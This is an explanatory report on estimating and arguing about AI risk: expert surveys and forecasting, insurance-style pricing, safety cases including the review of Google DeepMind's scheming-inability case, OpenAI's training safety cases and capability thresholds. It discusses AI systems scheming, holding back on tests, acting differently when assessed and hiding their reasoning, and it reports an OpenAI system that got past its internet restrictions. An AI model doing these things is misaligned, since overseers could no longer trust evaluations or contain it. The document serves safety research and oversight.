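2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. They don't have to agree. Often the discussion reveals a misunderstanding, such as one expert having pictured a bank while the others pictured a small factory.
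3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The analysts combine the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, has a similar structure. The experts usually don't meet. They send in ratings and written reasons, see an anonymous summary of everyone else's, and revise their own over several rounds.

For rare events, how analysts average experts' estimates can greatly change the result. Suppose four experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 2.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the four estimates' product, is 0.32%, about a ninth of the ordinary average.

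Analysts can also test the experts with questions whose answers they already know or soon will. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities, about nine should contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would catch five or fewer only about once in 600 tries, so a score of five is good evidence of overconfidence. For yes-or-no events, a common measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

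The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower average is better. Analysts can give more weight to the experts who score well.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the most prominent recent elicitation of expert judgement on AI risk. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. For each kind they claimed to know about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was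 over the next five years. They did this once assuming the world carries on as now and once assuming it adopts "pragmatic" safety measures. Between rounds, they saw how the others had answered and why.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic measures, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

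| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1%) | 5 to 10% |

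The intervals measure how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts' estimates might be from the truth.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale defined catastrophe separately for ten areas of harm. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, financial losses above 100 billion dollars, power cuts across several countries, the collapse of democracy worldwide and a global loss of privacy. These thresholds are very unequal. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly ten million dollars, so a million deaths would equal about ten trillion dollars, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

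Ordinary crime could also meet the financial threshold. If cybercrime already costs about 500 billion dollars a year, as one estimate suggests, a 4% increase sustained over five years would add 100 billion. The scale doesn't include California's condition that the harm come from a single incident. So an expert who gave the category covering cyberattacks and biological weapons a 20% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking of an engineered pandemic or of a modest rise in online theft. One participant asked whether to count total harm or only the difference from a world without AI, which is the baseline problem again. The published scale doesn't resolve this.

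The researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at ten billion dollars. They raised it after people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The level below catastrophic still stopped at ten billion, so an expert who expected a loss of 50 billion dollars had no correct box to choose. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

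The survey form may have raised the lowest figures too. Psychologists have found that people who divide points among several boxes tend to put something in every box. This may be partly why experts gave even the least alarming risks a 5% chance of catastrophe with safety measures in place. The list of risks includes exposure to toxic content and systems that work less well for some groups of people than for others.

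### Who answered, and what the averages hide

The researchers invited 826 people through the two of their four recruitment channels where they could track responses, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. People who work on AI risk and volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than other AI specialists. The experts also chose which risks to rate, so the ratings of each risk came mainly from people who specialise in it. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with safety measures.

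The panel answered no test questions with known answers, so nobody knows how well calibrated its members are. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of belief, not as real-world frequencies. They also report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. An average of 10% could mean that everybody said 10%, or that a fifth of the panel said 50% and the rest zero. A government might respond very differently to these two cases.

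Press coverage was less careful. TechTarget wrote that the survey "puts hard numbers behind a warning", and IDM, an Australian outlet, reported that the panel had found "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years. But the experts rated each risk separately, and nobody asked them how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If all 18 were descriptions of the same disaster, it would be 10%. The true chance between those two figures can't be determined from the study.

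Its public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, claims that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The paper supports a similar claim with two documents on American dam safety. Dam engineers can draw on records of past failures and on measurements of the dam itself. Applying a limit meant for their estimates to a survey average treats the average as the same kind of number.

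The comparison between the two scenarios is more reliable, since the same people used the same scale for both. They thought ordinary safety measures would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. But the survey described those measures in a single sentence, so different experts probably imagined different policies. The study is good evidence that a large group of specialists takes the risk of mass harm within five years seriously, but it is weak evidence for any particular percentage.

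### How forecasters have done on AI

Instead of subject experts, one can ask superforecasters, who are generalists who have repeatedly done well in forecasting competitions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate from June to October, with incentives for accuracy.

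By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts also differed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to broad differences in worldview that more discussion of AI was unlikely to settle.

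Nobody can score the extinction forecasts, but the tournament also asked about the near future. When the institute checked those forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. For the results that systems achieved by mid-2025 on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20%, and the experts 21%, 25% and 44%.

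An event with a 2.3% chance does sometimes happen, so a single miss proves little. Four misses in the same direction look more like a shared bias, although the four questions overlap because they all depend on the general pace of AI. These results do not show that the experts' higher estimates of extinction deserve more trust, because the experts also missed, though by less, and the questions were about what AI systems can do. The chance of extinction also depends on how people would use such systems, whether anyone could control them and how governments would respond, and none of the four results tests a forecaster's understanding of those things.

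### The case against extinction probabilities

The fullest criticism of these numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does. The comparisons proposed for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide almost no evidence about whether people would lose control of a system more capable than themselves. Current deaths from AI are no better guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology.

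Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, which lets them estimate the rate of impacts larger than any observed. Nobody has a comparable law for technology and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which people normally trust because of the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't justify this trust when the events are rare. They imagine forecaster F, who always gives the true probability, and forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. G could be overestimating some dangers ten-thousandfold. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F's average Brier score would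 be better. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million. G's error affects only one question in a hundred, and its effect there is tiny, since a 1% forecast for something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.0001 instead of zero.

Those enormous numbers depend partly on the assumption that F and G answer different questions, which lets luck hide the difference between them. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough if they answered the same questions. A test using only rare events would be quicker still. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, 1% was probably too high, because there would have been a 95% chance of at least one. Overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected in principle. At one in 10,000, though, the test needs 30,000 events, and these would still be other kinds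 of rare event. In the essay's example, someone who is excellent at predicting elections has no special authority on alien landings.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will report the high end. This last argument is weaker than the others, because an unsure forecaster can be right to report a number near the high end. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% should report the average, about 0.5%.

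Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in October 2026 with a new preface, in which they write that today's extinction estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024 and are "not the result of a validated model or method". They limit the objection to extinction from AI and approve of quantitative forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its long-running panel of AI experts. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to a specialist's estimate of the number of ransomware gangs, which police records could eventually contradict.

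### What forecasters reply

Molly Hickman works at Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. In her reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Hickman argues that everybody who discusses the future is forecasting, and that describing risks in words hides disagreements. When people call a risk "negligible", nobody can tell whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some restrictions on AI would make extinction more likely, and Hickman asks how much more likely.

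Her main example of what numbers add is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, news articles disagreed about whether it would happen. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. The example shows a forecast improving as evidence arrived, but it doesn't answer the objection to extinction forecasts, because wars between neighbours have many precedents and the question resolved within months.

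She is more persuasive on how numbers help people reason. Her invented example is someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day, and gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the starting estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it supports her case, since nobody could have spotted it if the person had said "negligible", "worrying" and "unlikely".

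A set of consistent numbers can still be wrong. Hickman proposes tracking who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress and trusting them less when they dismiss the dangers. By that rule, the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk lose some credibility after 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that how fast AI progresses and how dangerous it is are separate questions. Both sides agree that forecasters can be held to account on short-term questions, and Hickman thinks much of the value for policymakers lies in identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. Whether a government may act on a number that reasonable people reject depends as much on politics as on evidence.

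### AI systems in place of experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so SaferAI had an AI system simulate five security experts for most of its cyberattack scenarios. An AI system can repeat the exercise overnight whenever a new benchmark appears and record a reason for every figure.

The method is circular because analysts asked an AI system how much AI systems of about its own generation would help criminals. If its developer trained it to play down its abilities, or its training text exaggerates them, the risk estimate will contain the same error. A future system that behaves differently when it is being assessed could introduce such an error deliberately.

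Five simulated experts are also not five independent ones. If the errors of n estimates have a correlation of r with each other, averaging them is worth only as much as this number of independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation is 0.8, which is an assumed value, five characters played by one AI system count as about 1.2 independent judgements, and a thousand count as only 1.25. The formula also applies to people. Experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences count as fewer than their number suggests, though they have at least had different careers.

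Comparing simulated experts with human ones can't show whether either group is accurate. SaferAI's two groups could differ more than tenfold on the increase in total risk, and without data on that increase, nobody can say which was closer. Where they agree, the AI system may be repeating what specialists have published. A better test would use questions settled after the system's training ended, so that it could not have read the answers, though this would still leave doubt about its forecasts of rare disasters. The MIT team also used AI in its human panel, giving experts AI-written summaries of each other's comments alongside the originals.

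### Pricing imagined disasters

Forecasters can only assign probabilities to events that somebody has thought of. Scenarios of catastrophic AI risk have become increasingly detailed, but Jackson and colleagues note that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose combining scenario writing with forecasting. One team would write detailed stories of hypothetical catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters, who set the terms and prices of policies, would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would receive the combined figures, and the teams would then start again with new stories.

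*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the US government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks that it runs for terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers must estimate what they would lose in specified attacks that have never happened. One exercise described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, business interruption and medical costs of workers in the area.

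The simplest version of the mathematics adds up the losses from every catastrophe in a period:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If the number of catastrophes is independent of the size of their losses, the expected total loss is the yearly rate of catastrophes times the number of years times the average loss. Suppose underwriters expect a certain AI-enabled attack once in 50 years, at a cost of 40 billion dollars. The expected loss is 0.8 billion dollars a year. If they then think of a second attack, expected once in 100 years at a cost of 200 billion, the total rises to 2.8 billion a year.

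Adding the second story more than triples the estimate, although the world has not become more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues see this as the purpose of the exercise, because it moves events from the unimagined to the imagined, where someone can estimate the losses from them. An analyst who relied only on history would have no AI catastrophes to count and would put the loss at zero. That method is easy to improve on, and they accept that their own can't remove the uncertainty about events nobody has imagined.

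Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. Independence makes sense because a story feels more likely as it gains detail, although each added detail makes it less likely, and people who have spent weeks on a plot may be the worst judges of its probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect pricing to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since an underwriter would have to put a figure on each step of a far-fetched story.

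In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were asked how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that was. Insurers are well placed to estimate the loss because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But they learn to price ordinary risks from years of paying claims, and there have been no claims for AI catastrophes. A similar exercise for AI could produce reasonable figures for the cost of, say, a week-long shutdown of a national payment network, but the underwriters' estimate of how often to expect one would be as hard to check as a superforecaster's.

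## Safety cases: arguing that a system is acceptably safe

After a company estimates the risk from an AI system, somebody still has to explain why the system is safe enough to use. In many industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the British nuclear industry's formal adoption of safety cases to 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted them too. The regulator usually sets a goal, and the company has to show that it meets the goal by whatever means suit its system. This flexibility appeals to people who work on AI because detailed rules would quickly go out of date.

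### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this reactor can run safely for ten years". The company states which version of the system the claim covers, who will use it, with what tools, and for how long. It then collects evidence, such as test results, and argues that this evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. Companies usually split a big claim into subclaims, each with its own evidence.

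A good safety case also records doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. These are reasons to think that the claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it. The company has to answer each one or explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

Suppose a company plans to sell access to an AI system, X. It claims that for the next four months X will be unable to take over a corporate network for a user with no hacking skills. Its main evidence is that X failed in all 100 attempts to take over a simulated network. The argument needs six subclaims, and five of them depend on that test being valid.

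| Subclaim | Evidence | Does it depend on a valid test? |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated network is no harder to take over than real ones | Comparison by outside security specialists | **Yes.** If it is harder, X could fail the test and succeed elsewhere |
| X had the prompts and tools it needed to succeed | Records of the prompts, tools and computing budget | **Yes.** Better prompting might have produced a success |
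| X did its best | Search for signs that X recognised the test | **Yes.** A system that holds back scores the same as one that lacks the skill |
| X's true success rate is close to zero | 100 failures in 100 attempts | **Yes.** The testers need enough attempts, independent of each other |
| Users will have no better tools than the testers had | Product documentation | **Yes.** The result has to hold outside the laboratory |
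| X will not change for four months | A rule that any update triggers a new test | No |

Even if X fails a hundred times in a row, it may still have a small success rate, so the company should claim only that X rarely succeeds, not that it can't. A user might also combine X with another AI system that is good at the steps X finds hard, and addressing that possibility would take more tests and more pages. Anthropic, which published sketches of AI safety cases in 2024, expects that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

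The time limit matters because a new system can improve suddenly on its predecessor, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardest simulated network. A safety case based on the predecessor's failures there would have been useless for judging GPT-6 Astra.

### Confidence in the whole argument

Suppose a safety case has ten subclaims, all of which have to be true, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

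0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Reviewers who are very confident about every subclaim should therefore be only about 60% confident in the whole argument. To be 95% sure of it, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each subclaim. The other 40% is the chance that the argument has a flaw somewhere. This differs from the chance that the system is dangerous, because a system can be safe even if one of the reasons for thinking so is wrong.

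The ten subclaims may not be independent. If they all depend on the same simulated network being realistic, they may all be true or false together, and in that case confidence in the whole argument stays at 95%. If no two of them could be false at the same time, it falls to 50%. The ten separate figures are therefore enough to place confidence in the whole argument only somewhere between 50% and 95%.

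A weakness shared by two reasons lowers confidence more when either reason alone would be enough to support the safety case. If reviewers are 90% sure of each reason and the two are independent, they can be 99% sure that at least one is right. But if a single flaw, such as the AI system holding back in every test, would defeat both, the second reason may add nothing, leaving confidence at 90%.

Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021, leaves such calculations until late in the process. Reviewers first check whether the subclaims, if true, establish the claim above them. They then look for doubts, aiming for what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. If small doubts remain, someone must assess, report and accept the risk they pose.

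*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system can't help cybercriminals, and recommends expressing belief in the main claim as a probability. This probability could help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

Assurance 2.0 weighs each piece of evidence with confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

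strength = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Suppose an AI system without a dangerous ability would fail a certain test 95% of the time, and a system with the ability would fail it 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the system lacks the ability, so someone who started out undecided should become about 90% sure that the ability is absent. But suppose a capable system would fail half the time, because the testers prompt it badly or because it holds back. The ratio drops to 1.9, and the same person should be only about 66% sure. The test result is the same in both cases, so a reader can't judge how strong the evidence is from the score alone.

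### A review of Google DeepMind's argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Proving that a system has no such goals is very hard, so Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had them. The argument was that severe harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Google DeepMind used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

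*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter a developer's natural bias towards its own argument. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, had helped to invent the method they used to judge the case.

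They used confirmation theory to grade how strongly the test results supported each claim. The possible grades were strong, moderate, weak, mixed and disconfirming.

| Ability | Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| Stealth | It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
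| Situational awareness | Current systems do not reliably show the particular behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate |
| Situational awareness | They lack basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The safety case depends on the claims about real use. The reviewers didn't publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Also, most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would hold in deployment. Two members of the team weighed the evidence. They found this a useful discipline but did not find the grades directly useful. The grade "weak" is therefore a small team's judgement. It doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous, because a poor test can give weak support to a true claim.

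The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. An employee or an AI system with the right access might cause a disaster through one bad change that ordinary checks miss.

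These examples weaken Google DeepMind's case but don't refute it. Both were accidents, and much of Google DeepMind's text is about harm through scheming, although the claim at the top of its diagram covers severe harm of any kind. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, a billion dollars. Even so, the case included the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and supported it with a short paragraph arguing that such oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people.

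Several basic terms lacked definitions. Google DeepMind didn't say how much damage counts as severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold. It described the setting as "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. An AI system that helps write code for Android or Chrome could do far more damage than one that only a few researchers use.

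The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of their complaints, such as the missing analysis of hazards, are less serious. They praised the safety case's clarity and the publication of its tests, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

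The review also showed how slow this kind of scrutiny can be. Google DeepMind expected its case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months. A three-month review that started on the day of publication would leave one month to use the result, and this review came out almost a year after the case. But the reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading. They suggest that if they had been working closely with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

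### The safety engineers' critique

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that the AI work focuses on release, when a developer argues that a system is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step. A similar case for AI might describe how the developer changed the training to limit a system's knowledge of weapons, or how managers weighed the risks of a design whose reasoning people can't follow. It would also cover the time after release, until the developer retired the system.

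They also found faults in how AI researchers construct their arguments. One published template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The invented case for X would have the same fault if it reported the 100 failures and left out every other subclaim in the table. Another proposal would turn arguments into fixed standards, although a main attraction of safety cases is that they leave companies room to adapt.

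Some AI researchers want decision-makers to read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's argument took a more modest approach and wrote three "counter-cases", which separately attacked its reliance on tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the finished product alone. The third argues, much as Feakins and colleagues do, that good test results are not enough without evidence about the company's processes and organisation.

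AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to industries that have used them successfully. According to the critique, that record is no longer a reason to expect success with AI if the researchers leave out the methods those industries used.

AI researchers can answer part of this. Clymer and colleagues, in one of the early proposals for AI safety cases, focused on deployment but said their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues reply that separating training from deployment is the mistake. A better defence is that AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about the effects of their design decisions. An engineer can calculate how a second power supply changes the chance of losing all power, but a developer who changes the training data often has to test the system to find out the effect. A safety case covering the whole life of an AI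 system would therefore still depend heavily on tests, though it would include them at more stages and keep a better record of what the developer tried to prevent.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Greenblatt argues that they harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They share his worry about "paper safety", where a company writes the document to satisfy a requirement and nobody learns anything from it.

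AI-written documents could make paper safety more common. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. An AI system can now produce a coherent document that no person fully understands. The researchers propose requiring the decision-maker to explain the case, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they don't understand. They designed tests of this kind for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

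### What companies have produced and promised

Anthropic described its 2024 documents as sketches of an argument's structure, without the detailed measurements that a full safety case would need. Google DeepMind's 2025 case included test results for a real system. Companies that build products on general-purpose AI systems would benefit from similar cases for the systems they buy, but according to the 2026 paper on understanding, developers don't provide them.

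OpenAI made the strongest promise, on 28 September 2026. It had recently paused training of its most capable systems after one of them got past its internet restrictions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward a system for completing tasks well. OpenAI wanted this documentation to eventually reach the level of a safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because AI systems develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

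The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) describes the guidelines that came with the proposal. Developers should avoid rewarding systems for cheating, track how often systems recognise that they are being tested, and stop training if that rate passes a set limit. They should also keep records that an AI system can't alter, and automatically pause training when a serious alert comes in. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, the stage most earlier AI safety cases dealt with.

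Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026). The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These rules would give staff a reason to take the safety case seriously, but everyone with a veto would be an OpenAI employee.

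OpenAI restarted this training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) that the company had first added safeguards and cut off internet access. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. An argument that OpenAI's containment was secure would have had flaws that only outsiders pointed out.

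By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a system could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also said the new requirements slow its releases. This is more than an aspiration, but outsiders can't judge whether the arguments are sound without published cases.

Some outside checks have begun. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. Apollo will spend four months examining four claims:

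- training did not encourage the system to work against its developers;
- strong tests do not make it do so;
- it has not tried to do so during internal use;
- its reasoning would give it away if it did.

Only the second claim depends mainly on the usual kind of test. Apollo can check the first against training records and the third against logs of real use, both of which are closer to the evidence that safety engineers ask for. The fourth is harder to establish because a system that hid its reasoning well would leave little evidence.

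Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

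### Combining safety cases with risk models

A safety case argues that a claim is true, while a risk model estimates how likely various harms are and how bad they would be. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should feed into safety cases, and that a company that has written a safety case still needs a list of scenarios and an estimate of harm. For example, a developer could have a persuasive argument about scheming but no estimate of the damage from ordinary criminals.

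Google DeepMind's safety case shows what a risk model could have added. The reviewers had to work out for themselves how an internally deployed system might cause severe harm. They found routes to harm that the case did not properly cover, including staff relying on AI so heavily that their own checks weaken, and unreliability in an important service. A list of scenarios drawn up beforehand would have shown which dangers the claim covered, and estimates of their severity would have helped to decide how strong the argument needed to be.

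Risk models also need safety cases. SaferAI's cyberattack model uses benchmark scores to estimate how much AI helps criminals, which requires an argument that those benchmarks are good enough stand-ins for real attacks. Some safety rules also don't involve probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm requirements for unacceptable events. Aviation, for example, requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Developers can use a safety case to argue that a design meets such a rule, but current AI systems are too opaque for most such guarantees.

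The two methods can also share numbers. Suppose a risk model estimates that an AI system will add two million dollars a year to the damage from cybercrime if its safeguards work, and 60 million if they fail. The developer's safety case argues that they work. If a regulator is 95% sure of that, the expected extra damage is 4.9 million dollars a year:

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 4.9

If the regulator is only 60% sure, the figure rises to 25.2 million, and 24 million of that comes from the possibility that the safeguards fail. The regulator would then learn more from better evidence about the safeguards than from a more precise estimate of the damage when they work.

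## Capability thresholds in company policies and in law

Developers cannot write a full safety case every time they change an AI system, so they need a rule for when to require more evidence and stronger protection. Most large developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR compared twelve company policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

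### From a named ability to a safeguard

The company first names an ability that would make a system dangerous, such as guiding a beginner through making a known pathogen. It then chooses tests for that ability and runs them on each important new system. Senior staff use the results to decide whether the system has reached the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, identity checks for some users, and better protection against theft of the system.

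Tests often leave decision-makers unsure whether a system has a dangerous ability, so developers have increasingly added the safeguards whenever they can't rule the ability out. This is cautious, but once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to pay for the expensive studies that would show whether the system needed them.

### What each company counts as dangerous

The table paraphrases the main thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. The Anthropic entries come from the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The others come from OpenAI's April 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy.

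| Company and level | What a system at this level could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | A world with AI no better than in 2023 |
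| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Give beginners with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal | Not stated |
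| Google DeepMind (cyber) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

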